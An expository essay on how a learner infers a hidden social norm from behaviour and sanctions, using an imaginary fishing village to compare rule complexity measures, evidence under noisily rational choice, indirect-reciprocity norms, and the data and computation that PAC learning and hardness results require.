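# Learning hidden norms from strategic behaviour, and how rule complexity affects it

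## What it means to learn a hidden norm

A norm is a shared rule about which behaviour is permitted and which is forbidden, usually backed by sanctions. It is hidden from a learner who has no statement of it and must infer it from what others do, and sometimes from whom they punish. People who join a workplace, marry into a family or move abroad have to learn norms this way. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026), which tests whether language models can do the same, uses the example of a new employee in a care home who has to find out when someone may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. A robot working in the home would have to learn the same norms, and a person who wanted to know what rule the robot was following would have to infer it in a similar way.

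An imaginary fishing village makes the problem small enough to see whole. Four yes/no facts describe each occasion on which somebody might fish: the stock is low, it is spawning season, the fisher is an elder, a neighbour has already fished today. Together they make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 situations, and the village's norm settles in which of them fishing is wrong. Three candidates will come up again and again:

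- Rule A forbids fishing when the stock is low.
- Rule B forbids fishing when the stock is low, but exempts elders.
- Rule C forbids fishing when an odd number of the four facts hold.

Six of the sixteen situations show how the rules differ.

| Stock low | Spawning | Elder | Neighbour has fished | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | permitted | permitted | permitted |
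| yes | no | no | no | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| yes | no | no | yes | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| yes | no | yes | no | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| yes | yes | yes | no | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| no | no | yes | no | permitted | permitted | forbidden |

### The content of a norm and its force

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, represent a norm as a function ν of an agent's history h, the sequence of states and actions so far. ν(h) = 0 if the history complies with the norm and ν(h) = 1 if it violates it. The function takes a history because some norms can't be broken by a single act. For example, if a fisher who borrows a net must return it mended within three days, a violation consists of borrowing the net and then not returning it mended in that time. The fishing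 rules are simpler because the label depends only on the four facts and the choice to fish or stay ashore. Staying ashore is always labelled 0.

Such a function specifies a norm's content but not whether anybody follows it. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and would prefer to conform, provided that they expect enough others to conform and believe that enough others expect it of them. Because this preference is conditional, a norm can exist even when few people act on it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They were avoiding situations where the norm of reciprocity would apply, so a visitor could have watched for weeks without seeing anyone keep it or break it.

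A sanction is a response by others that leaves the violator worse off. Besides fines, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts correction, disapproving body language, gossip, ostracism and violence. In the village, neighbours might refuse to help haul the offender's boat up the beach. Li and colleagues include sanctions in the definition of a norm, while Bicchieri allows for norms that nobody enforces. Ostrom and Basurto (2010), in *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change*, call a prescription a "rule" if it carries an assigned sanction and a "norm" if it does not. The disagreement is mostly about words, but whether a norm is enforced matters in practice because a learner has one less source of evidence when it isn't.

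### What else could keep the boats in harbour

Suppose a stranger watches the harbour for a month and finds that no boat goes out when the stock is low. Rule A would explain this, but so would several other things. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, trace enduring regularities in human action to rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world. The stranger has seen only the regularity, not which of these produced it.

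The boats may stay in because ice closes the harbour in the months when fish are scarce, which is a physical constraint. Ostrom and Basurto start from a situation without rules, in which each participant may take any physically possible action. A norm does not reduce the set of physically possible actions. A fisher under Rule A can still fish a low stock, but he will have to answer for it afterwards.

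Each fisher may instead be staying home because a small catch would not cover the cost of fuel. Staying home is then a strategy, a word Ostrom and Basurto use to mean an individual's plan for getting what he wants, given what he knows. If fuel became cheaper, the fishers would go out again and nobody would object.

Two agents can have different preferences without either being wrong. One fisher may stay ashore because poor catches depress him, while his neighbour may feel differently. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when people apply a norm, they judge an act right or wrong by a standard, not by personal preference. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan make the same distinction in their model. Each agent has its own reward function, which represents its desires, but the agents assume that one set of norms applies to all of them.

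Conventions are harder to tell apart from norms, because people share them too. David Lewis (1969) defined a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Some groups shake hands and others bow, and either works as long as everyone in the group does the same. If the village boats all keep to the right at the harbour mouth, a skipper who keeps left gains nothing and risks a collision. Rule A is different, because a fisher who breaks it alone benefits by coming home with fish. Bicchieri likewise holds that conventions do not conflict with narrow self-interest, while social norms often do.

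Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people come to expect conformity and reproach those who depart from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's reply that this tendency is not enough to make conventions norms, because rational agents could keep up a convention in Lewis's sense without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. This debate matters to a learner who wants to know what would happen if the incentives changed, but not to one who only wants to stay out of trouble.

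All these explanations fit what the stranger saw in a month at the harbour. The stranger can tell them apart when somebody goes out anyway, by whether the others react. But where people keep a prohibition well, hardly anybody breaks it. Bicchieri points out that observers usually do not see the forbidden act, and cannot tell from its absence alone whether a prohibition or something else is responsible. She adds that newcomers abroad learn many such norms only by trial and error. Learning algorithms have the same difficulty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe learners that mistook "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" for real ones, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists detecting prohibitions without enforcement as a separate research question.

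### Games, equilibria and imperfect choosers

How much a fisher gains from a day's fishing often depends on what other fishers do. Game theorists call any such situation a game. Behaviour is strategic when an agent chooses it by considering how others will act or respond. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent would gain if it alone changed its strategy.

Two fishers on a low-stock day face the payoffs that Bicchieri uses for the prisoner's dilemma. If both stay ashore, each gets 3. If both fish, each gets 1. If only one fishes, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other man does, fishing yields 1 more than staying ashore, so the only equilibrium is the one in which both fish. Suppose the village then imposes a sanction worth 2 on anyone who fishes. If the other man stays ashore, fishing now yields 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from staying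 ashore. If the other man fishes, fishing yields 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than 0, so the only equilibrium is now the one in which both stay ashore.

Bicchieri also describes a change that doesn't require a fine. Someone who follows the norm conditionally most prefers that both people hold back, then that both fish, then that only they fish, and lastly that only the other person fishes. When two people share this ranking, there are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both fish, and their expectations of each other determine which occurs. A stranger who arrived while everyone was fishing would conclude that the village had no norm, but by Bicchieri's definition it would still have one.

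People also make mistakes. If we assumed that fishers always take their best option, a single boat out on a low-stock day would rule out Rule A, even if that fisher had made a mistake. Researchers therefore often assume noisily rational choice, in which people are more likely to take better actions but do not always take the best one. In the version that *Human irrationality* (2021) calls the most popular stochastic model in this line of work, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably the agent optimises. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity it chooses only the best actions.

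As an example, assume that fishing is worth 2 to a fisher and staying ashore 0, that a violation subtracts 3 through fines or guilt, and that β is 1. Without a norm against fishing, he fishes with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88. With the norm, fishing is worth −1 and the probability drops to about 0.27. On a given morning, a learner is therefore about six times as likely to see him stay ashore if the norm exists as if it does not (0.73 against 0.12), and about three times as likely to see him fish if there is no norm as if there is one.

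The strength of this evidence depends heavily on β. At β = 3, the same quiet morning would favour the norm by about 385 to 1, so a learner who overestimates how reliably the fishers optimise will draw conclusions too quickly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a related result, from theory and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful when a learner tries to infer what people want. A learner can also mistake part of a rule for noise. For example, a learner who believes in Rule A can dismiss every trip an elder makes at low stock as a lapse. On the figures above, with β back at 1, three such trips favour Rule B by about 35 to 1, but only a learner who has considered Rule B can use this evidence.

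*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a reasonable argument for the exponential form. It shows that if all we know about an agent is that it does acceptably well on average, the exponential distribution is the one that adds no further assumptions about its choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether we should assume only this. It objects that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, and that people act for reasons that a single scale of value leaves out.

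### What the learner sees, and what counts as success

The learner in the village sees the state of affairs (the four facts), what each person does and, in some communities, who suffers a sanction. The learner cannot see the norm, and usually cannot see each person's desires, how reliably he pursues them or whether he knows the norm himself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simplify part of this problem by having their learner assume that everyone else knows the norm for certain, though they concede that the others may be just as unsure. In their view, visible sanctions are both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it.

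Success can mean several things, and a learner may achieve one without the others. Compliance alone is easy. A newcomer who never fishes complies with Rules A, B and C without knowing any of them, but goes hungry. This is a good reason to ask, as Li and colleagues do, whether the learner completes its own task without a violation, and to check separately whether it can state the norm and apply it in new places.

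Stating a rule is a different skill from following it. People follow many norms intuitively, and psychologists disagree about whether the mind stores them as anything like sentences. According to some theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mind stores a norm as a practised skill or a learned map of what brings reward. An old fisher might follow Rule B perfectly all his life and still explain it poorly when asked.

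Predicting other people's behaviour takes knowledge that complying with a norm does not. Rules A and B require exactly the same conduct from a young fisher. She can live under Rule B for years while believing in Rule A, and make no mistake until she scolds an elder for going out, which Rule B allows. She will also misjudge what she may do once she becomes an elder. The same problem arises more broadly in new situations. Someone who arrived in autumn and memorised whether going out was allowed on each day so far may still not know the rule for the spawning season.

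### The newcomer and the overseer

A newcomer is an agent that enters a community and has to learn its norm. She has to earn a living while bound by the norm, and she learns from the sanctions her mistakes bring. She can test whether fishing is allowed after a neighbour has been out by trying it. She can also copy others, but this is risky because the norm may treat them differently. Under Rule B, a young newcomer who copies an elder when the stock is low will be sanctioned, and will soon have to haul her boat up the beach without help.

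An overseer is a person or system that tries to infer the rule an agent follows in order to judge or correct the agent. A fisheries inspector who reads the harbour log from a distant office is one example. He does not fish and is not bound by the rule. The log may record departures but not quarrels on the beach, and the fishers may know that he reads it. He also cannot assume that they share a norm, since each may be acting on a preference or strategy of their own. An overseer usually starts with a model of how agents choose and uses it to infer which aims would make the observed actions likely. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if such a model cannot explain what people do when their aims are known, it will be impossible to recover the right aims from behaviour alone.

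The newcomer's and the inspector's tasks both depend on the kind of rule the village has. Under Rule A, one of the four facts decides what is forbidden, and the other three are irrelevant. Rule B adds a second fact, which matters only when the stock is low. Under Rule C, all four facts matter in every situation, and changing any one of them turns forbidden into permitted or permitted into forbidden. Rule C is no stricter than Rule A, because each forbids exactly eight of the sixteen situations. A villager could also explain either rule in a sentence.

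## How the complexity of a norm is measured

Researchers measure the complexity of a norm in several ways, and these do not all rank the three rules in the same order. In English, Rule A ("forbids fishing when the stock is low") takes seven words, Rule B ten and Rule C eleven, so by word count Rule C is barely more complex than Rule B. But a villager under Rule C has to check four facts before every trip, and a villager whose language had no word for "odd" would need a long list to write the rule down.

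### Description length depends on the language

The description length of a rule is the size of its shortest statement in a given language. The size of a logical formula is easy to measure by counting its literals, where each appearance of a fact or its negation is one literal. Rule A, "low", has one literal, and Rule B, "low and not elder", has two.

For Rule C, the count depends on what the language allows. Suppose it allows only and-clauses joined by "or" (disjunctive normal form). A clause that left out one of the four facts would cover two situations that differ only in that fact, and Rule C forbids one and permits the other. Each clause must therefore contain all four facts, so it covers only one situation. Rule C forbids eight situations, so it needs 8 × 4 = 32 literals.

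Rule C needs half as many literals in a language where "and", "or" and "not" can nest freely. "Exactly one of low and spawning" can be written as "(low and not spawning) or (not low and spawning)", which has four literals. "Exactly one of elder and neighbour" also takes four. Rule C forbids fishing when exactly one of these two statements is true, so its formula includes each statement once as it stands and once negated. Each of these four parts has four literals, which makes 16 in total. V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that no such formula is shorter. His lower bound is the square of the number of pairs of situations that differ in one fact and get different verdicts, divided by the product of the numbers of forbidden and permitted situations. For Rule C this is 32² / (8 × 8) = 16, and for Rule A it is 8² / (8 × 8) = 1.

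If the language also has "exclusive or" (xor), meaning "one or the other but not both", Rule C can be written as "low xor spawning xor elder xor neighbour", which has four literals.

The choice of basic facts matters as much as the choice of connectives. Suppose the villagers had a word, "crossed", for occasions when an odd number of the four facts hold, but no word for a low stock. Rule C would then be a single literal. Rule A would take 32 literals to write as a list, because the stock is low exactly when an odd number of "crossed", "spawning", "elder" and "neighbour" hold. Both vocabularies distinguish the same sixteen situations. "Crossed" does seem artificial, since nobody can see that an occasion is crossed without looking at the other facts. This is a good reason to prefer the ordinary vocabulary, but it is based on what people can observe, not on logic.

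Kolmogorov complexity is meant to measure an object's complexity without depending on a particular language. It is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a general-purpose programming language, that outputs the object. The invariance theorem states that the lengths for any two such languages differ by at most a constant number of bits, which is the same for all objects. This is because a programmer can write an interpreter for each language in the other and put it in front of any program, so the constant need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

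The choice of language therefore hardly matters for objects with very long descriptions, but the village's rules are too small for this to help. A table with one bit for each situation describes any of them in 16 bits, and an interpreter is usually far longer than that, so the theorem doesn't show whether Rule A or Rule C is simpler. The theorem also applies only to general-purpose languages. Between more limited languages, the difference in description length can keep growing as the number of facts increases. With ten facts instead of four, Rule C would take 5,120 literals as a list of and-clauses and ten with "exclusive or". Also, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, which is one reason why people who study norms usually pick a limited language and count literals.

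### One rule and the class it belongs to

Each of the sixteen situations can be permitted or forbidden, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. These rules form a hypothesis class, the set of candidate rules that a learner considers. The size of the class is separate from the complexity of any one rule. Rule A has one literal whether the learner considers 65,536 candidates or three. A learner who has narrowed the candidates down to A and C needs only one well-chosen observation to decide between them, however long Rule C is. The simplest bounds on how many observations a learner needs depend on the size of the class.

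The two quantities are connected, because no language can give short descriptions to most of the rules in a large class. There are only 32,767 strings of fewer than 15 bits, so more than half of the 65,536 rules need 15 bits or more in any binary code. A language can give Rule C a short description, but only by giving other rules longer ones.

Leaving candidates out can also distort a model's results. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found more cooperation with three hand-picked strategies than with the full set of strategies that depend on the opponent's last move. They recommend including all strategies with the same computational demands.

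### Memory and attention

Some norms are complex because people have to keep track of the past. Computer scientists describe this demand with a finite-state machine, or automaton. The machine has a set of states, including a starting state, and a response for each state. A table gives the next state for every combination of state and event. The measure of complexity is the number of states in the smallest machine that checks the norm. For the rule that a fisher must return a borrowed net within three days, the machine needs five states: no net on loan, first day, second day, third day, and overdue. Changing the limit to thirty days changes only one word of the rule but raises the number of states to 32.

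The fishing rules do not depend on earlier days, so a machine that takes in all four facts at once needs no memory to apply any of them. If the facts arrive one at a time, for example in the order stock, elder, spawning, neighbour, Rule C needs two states, one for an even number of true facts so far and one for an odd number. A villager could apply it by turning a shell over each time a fact holds. Rule A needs three states, one to start in and two to store the answer about the stock while the other facts arrive. Rule B needs four, because it also needs a state for when the stock is low and the answer about the elder has not yet arrived. By this measure, Rule C is the simplest of the three.

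It also requires the most attention, because people must check four facts every time, compared with one for Rule A. Rule B requires checking 1.5 facts on average if all sixteen situations are equally common, because its second fact matters only half the time. Some facts are also harder to find out than others. Everyone may know who the elders are, but somebody must have seen whether a neighbour has fished today.

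| Measure | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literals, as and-clauses joined by "or" | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Literals, with "and", "or" and "not" in any order | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Literals, with "exclusive or" as well | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| States, with the facts arriving one at a time | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Facts consulted, on average | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

### Norms about whom to help

The most detailed work on what information a norm uses comes from models of indirect reciprocity, where people who help earn a reputation that later brings them help from others. In the usual model, a donor can give up some of their own payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit, or refuse. A bystander sees the choice and uses a table, the norm, to assign the donor a new reputation, good or bad, which the whole community then shares.

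A first-order norm depends only on what the donor did. There are two acts and two possible verdicts on each, so there are 2² = 4 such norms. A second-order norm also depends on the recipient's reputation, which makes four cases and 2⁴ = 16 norms. A third-order norm adds the donor's own current reputation, for eight cases and 2⁸ = 256 norms. Each order includes the ones below it, since a norm's verdicts need not change with the extra fact.

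| Norm | How a donor earns a good reputation | Order | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | by helping anyone | first | 1 |
| Simple standing | by helping anyone, or refusing a bad recipient | second | 2 |
| Stern judging | by helping a good recipient, or refusing a bad one | second | 4 |
| Judging | by helping a good recipient or, if already good, refusing a bad one | third | 5 |

Under stern judging, a man in the village would keep his good name only if he helped haul the boats of neighbours in good standing and refused to haul an offender's. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with its own third-order norm. When tribes came into conflict, the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's, and stern judging eventually prevailed. They attribute its success partly to its lack of ambiguity. In every encounter one move is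 good and the other bad, and a single good move restores a lost reputation.

Stern judging, which they call simple, is simple only compared with norms of higher order. It gives the donor a bad reputation when exactly one of two facts holds: the donor helped, or the recipient is good. This is Rule C with two facts instead of four, and no second-order norm is more complex by the count of literals.

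Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) made that comparison in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*. They added fourth-order norms, which also depend on the recipient's previous reputation. With four yes/no inputs there are 65,536 norms, as many as there are possible fishing rules. They measured a norm's complexity by the number of literals in the shortest list of and-clauses that expresses it. This ranges from 0, for a norm under which everybody is good, to 32, for norms of Rule C's form. They simulated a population of 50 under each norm. Members started with random strategies for deciding whom to help and tended to copy others with higher payoffs. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5, and members sometimes made mistakes.

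Under stern judging, donors helped in more than 90% of encounters, and no norm with more literals did better. About 0.2% of fourth-order norms exceeded 90%, compared with about 2% of third-order norms. Simple standing sustains cooperation when members can use only third-order information, but it failed when they could use more elaborate strategies.

Under all the norms that worked, a donor becomes good by helping someone who is good now and was good before, and becomes bad by refusing to help them. A good donor who meets someone who is bad now and was bad before stays good by refusing and becomes bad by helping. Simple standing does not fit this pattern because it rewards donors for helping people who are persistently bad.

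Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the type of formula, and expect other types to save a few literals in some cases. For norms of Rule C's form, other types can save half the literals, so the upper end of their scale is less reliable than it looks. Their conclusion about stern judging is more reliable, because under any norm with the successful pattern, the verdict on helping reverses when the recipient changes from good to bad, and a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" needs at least four literals to express that.

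But the simulations apply only to norms that everybody already shares. When Santos and colleagues penalized complexity, they penalized the strategy a member used, not the learning of the norm. Pacheco and colleagues set aside how people learn the norm.

Adding a third reputation value, "neutral", increases the number of third-order norms from 256 to 3¹⁸ = 387,420,489, because each norm must assign one of three verdicts to each of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, reduced this to 64,573,605 by counting norms that differ only in the names of the labels as one. They then combined each norm with the 512 possible rules for when to help and searched the resulting 33 billion or so pairs on a supercomputer.

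A norm in this huge class can still be simple. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, asked people to judge a donor in one of the 18 cases. The combined answers fit a short rule in which helping raises a reputation by one step and refusing lowers it by one, except that refusing a bad recipient leaves it unchanged. The participants took the donor's earlier reputation into account, but the paper also cites experiments in which people preferred to judge by the act alone.

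### What makes a known rule costly to follow

None of these counts shows what people find difficult. *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (Oprea, 2020) measured this by paying 275 participants, mostly undergraduates, to follow 14 rules each and then asking how much they would need to be paid to follow them again. Participants read each rule on a screen, saw letters appear at random, and had to type the correct response 20 times in a row. Afterwards they stated the lowest payment they would accept to repeat each rule instead of a trivial one that paid $2. The cost of a rule is the amount above $2. A random draw decided whether they got the harder rule and at what price, so they had no reason to misstate the amount.

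| Rule | States as worded | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type x until a appears, then y for good | 2 | $0.69 | 15 s |
| Type x until b appears, then y until a appears, then start over | 2 | $1.00 | 57 s |
| Type x until b has appeared three times, then y until a appears, then start over | 4 | $1.23 | 49 s |
| Type x until a appears, y until b, x until b, y until a, then start over | 4 | $1.73 | 74 s |
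| Type x until b appears, y until a, x until b, y until a, then start over | 4 | $1.79 | 73 s |

An extra state added about $0.24 to the cost. An extra transition, meaning one more event to watch for, added about half as much. Ending in a permanent state lowered a rule's cost by about as much as an extra state raised it. This suggests that shunning an offender forever takes less mental effort than shunning him until he makes amends.

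People did not always follow a rule in its simplest form. The rule in the last row of the table is the $1.00 rule written out twice. It always requires the same responses, yet participants would pay $0.79 more to avoid it. Counting, however, made some rules easier. "Three times" takes extra states in a finite-state machine, but people can keep a tally, and participants would pay about $0.50 less to avoid this rule than the four-state rule in the fourth row. Description length therefore matters to people, and the relevant language is partly the one in which they received the rule.

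Participants also got faster with practice, needing about a third less time after ten more rounds with one of the two hardest rules. Among those who had initially made almost no mistakes, the cost fell by more than the equivalent of two states, but only about half of this reduction remained when Oprea changed the letters and kept the structure. Working out the final response in one's head cost about $0.30 more than typing each step. Participants differed a great deal, and just under 10% would pay nothing to avoid any of the rules.

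Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested whether people avoid complex rules because they dislike keeping track of past events. Most participants chose rules with fewer states even when these earned them less. When a computer tracked past events for them, they switched to the most complex rules, which were also the best. By the same reasoning, a village that keeps a public record of who has borrowed which net could follow a more complex norm than one that relies on memory.

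A rule that is easy to follow can still be hard to learn. In *On the complexity of forming mental models* (Kendall and Oprea, 2024), participants saw twelve inputs with the resulting outputs and were asked to predict the next twelve outputs without being told the rule. The number of states, which mattered so much when people knew the rule, was a poor predictor of whether they could infer it. The number of inputs and outputs a person has to attend to in order to use the rule was a much better predictor. For example, anyone who knows Rule C can apply it by turning over a shell, but a newcomer can keep track of any three of the four facts and still find that fishing is forbidden exactly half the time, whatever those three facts turn out to be.

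## How much data and computation a rule demands

A newcomer may fail to learn a norm because she has too few observations, so several rules still fit everything she has seen. She may also have seen enough to single out one rule but lack the computation to find it. Some rules need few observations but an enormous amount of computation, so it makes sense to work out the two requirements separately.

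### How many observations are enough

Suppose the newcomer watches m occasions, each drawn independently from the same mix of situations, and after each one somebody tells her correctly whether fishing was permitted. From a finite hypothesis class H that contains the true norm, she adopts any rule that fits everything she has seen. She wants a rule that misjudges at most a fraction ε of future occasions, and she accepts a probability δ that bad luck leaves her with a worse one. Leslie Valiant introduced this model, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. It covers any yes/no judgement. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces it with a learner who predicts from colour and softness whether a papaya will be tasty.

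Call a rule bad if it misjudges more than a fraction ε of occasions. A bad rule agrees with the true norm on one random occasion with probability less than 1 − ε, and on all m occasions with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them still fits is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, a step that *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains for non-specialists. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this probability is at most |H|e^(−εm). It is no more than δ if

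m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the village tracks ten yes/no facts instead of four. An and-rule forbids fishing when every condition on a list holds, as in "low and not elder". For each fact, the rule can require it to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and-rules. Since ln(59,049) is about 11 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, about 10 × (11 + 3) = 140 observations suffice. For the class of all 2¹⁰²⁴ rules over ten facts, the bound rises to 7,128 observations. This is only about fifty times as many, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size.

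The bound gives a sufficient number of observations, but fewer can be enough. With four facts and all 65,536 rules, the bound is 141. If the sixteen situations are equally common, 59 observations are enough for a newcomer who memorises verdicts. By then, the probability that two or more situations remain unseen is below 5%, and a newcomer who is wrong about only one situation misjudges a sixteenth of occasions, or about 6%.

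Rule C looks much easier to learn by this measure. It is a parity rule, which forbids fishing when an odd number of the facts on some list hold. Ten facts allow 1,024 such lists, so 100 observations are enough for a newcomer who knows that the norm is a parity rule, fewer than she would need if she knew it was an and-rule.

### Charging each rule for its length

The derivation gave every rule in the class the same share of the risk δ. A learner can instead give larger shares to rules with short descriptions. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes bounds of this kind, in which a uniform preference over a finite class is one special case. If a rule takes L bits to write down, its share is δ × 2^(−L). These shares add up to at most δ as long as no description is the beginning of another. The same steps as before then give

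m ≥ (1/ε)(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

A newcomer who always adopts the shortest rule that fits gets this guarantee with L equal to the length of the true norm, because the rule she adopts can't be longer than that.

One way to encode rules over ten facts is to use five bits for each literal, of which there are twenty. After each literal, 0 ends the rule, 10 means "and", and 11 means "or" and starts a new clause. A language that also has "exclusive or" can use 110 for "or" and 111 for "exclusive or".

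| Rule | Bits | Sufficient observations |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 6 | 72 |
| Rule B | 13 | 121 |
| Rule C, as and-clauses joined by "or" | 223 | 1,576 |
| Rule C, with "exclusive or" | 30 | 238 |

All four figures are far below 7,128, although the learner has not excluded any rule in advance. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) makes the general point that the size of the class does not matter if the rules that fit the data are ones the learner considered likely beforehand. But the bound is no better than before for the many rules without a short description.

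The newcomer must also choose her language before she sees the data. If she could invent the word "crossed" after a month of watching, she could make almost any rule look short. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* presents the finite-class theorem as a partial justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. This seems right, but the theorem shows only that the newcomer can learn the norm from little evidence if it is short in her language. It does not show that norms tend to be simple.

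### Infinitely many candidates

Counting rules does not work when the class is infinite. The village might forbid fishing whenever the stock is below a limit, which could be any number of tonnes. This norm is still easy to learn. The newcomer sets her limit at the highest stock at which she has seen fishing forbidden, so she errs only when the stock is between her limit and the true one. She errs on more than 10% of occasions only if none of her observations fell in the stretch just below the true limit that accounts for 10% of occasions. The probability that m observations all fall outside that stretch is 0.9^m, which is below 5% once m reaches 29.

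The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension explains why so few observations are enough. It is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a rule matching every possible combination of verdicts. A tonnage limit can permit or forbid fishing at any one stock level, but no limit forbids fishing at the higher of two levels and permits it at the lower, so the VC dimension is 1. A closed season with a start date and an end date has a VC dimension of 2, because no such season forbids fishing on the first and last of three dates and permits it on the one between them. The class of all rules over four facts has a VC dimension of 16.

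*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) restates the known result that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In the worst case, the number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε, and no learner can do much better. And-rules and parity rules over ten facts both have VC dimension 10, so they need similar amounts of data, but they can require very different amounts of computation.

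### Enough data and too much computation

And-rules take little computation to learn. The newcomer starts with a list of all twenty literals. Whenever she sees an occasion when fishing is forbidden, she crosses off the literals that were false, and the remaining literals form her rule. The running time grows in proportion to the number of facts and observations. Computer scientists generally call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

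Parity rules are also easy to learn if every label is correct, because each observation acts as an equation. Suppose the newcomer knows that the village has a parity rule over the four original facts. Fishing is forbidden when only "low" holds, so "low" is on the list. It is permitted when only "low" and "neighbour" hold, so "neighbour" must also be on the list to make the number even. It is permitted when only "low" and "elder" hold, so "elder" is on the list for the same reason. It is forbidden when only "low", "spawning" and "elder" hold, so "spawning" is on the list to make the number odd. These four observations leave only Rule C out of sixteen candidates. With more facts, she can still solve the equations in polynomial time.

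A few wrong labels ruin this method, because solving the equations means adding them together, and the errors accumulate. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of ten equations is wrong about 45% of the time, and the sum of fifty is wrong almost half the time. She could still compare every parity rule with the data and keep the one with the fewest disagreements. With a hundred facts, this takes only somewhat more than the 724 observations that suffice without noise, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules to compare. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* examines this problem, called learning parity with noise. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and researchers widely believe that none exists. She can still search for a rule as short as Rule C, because a hundred facts allow only about 3.9 million lists of four.

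A problem can also be hard because of the form the learner's answer must take. Take norms with two and-clauses, such as "low and not elder, or spawning and neighbour". Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, describe a result by Leonard Pitt and Valiant that learning such norms is NP-hard if the answer must also have two and-clauses. For NP-hard problems, nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. But the same norm is equivalent to "(low or spawning) and (low or neighbour) and (not elder or spawning) and (not elder or neighbour)". A learner who treats every such "or" pair as a new fact can use the crossing-off method for and-rules and finish in polynomial time. Combinations of these pairs can express more norms, so the bound on the data she needs is higher. For ten facts,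 it is about 250 observations for the original class and about 1,417 for the larger one.

Norms about sequences of events raise the same difficulty. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) studied norms with a triggering condition, a prohibited or required state, and a deadline. In the rule about borrowed nets, borrowing is the trigger, returning the net mended is the required state, and the end of the third day is the deadline. Given records of behaviour labelled good or bad, the task is to find a norm that every bad record violates and no good record does. They proved that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, even with no limit on the norm's length. Their proof encodes a standard logic puzzle in invented records, so that choosing which events count as the deadline amounts to solving the puzzle. Finding the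 smallest change that makes an existing prohibition fit the records is also NP-complete.

They also show that a norm of this kind can't separate some good records from bad ones. If a good record and a bad one differ only in that the first state occurs twice in the bad one, no such norm can tell them apart, because it can't count repetitions. To learn the three-day limit, the newcomer therefore needs records that mark which day of the loan it is.

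Changing the language does not always help. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, found that learning formulas in three widely used logics of time is NP-complete if they may contain any number of connectives such as "and". Learning a small automaton is harder still. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) recounts a proof by Pitt and Manfred Warmuth that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton within a polynomial factor of the smallest size.

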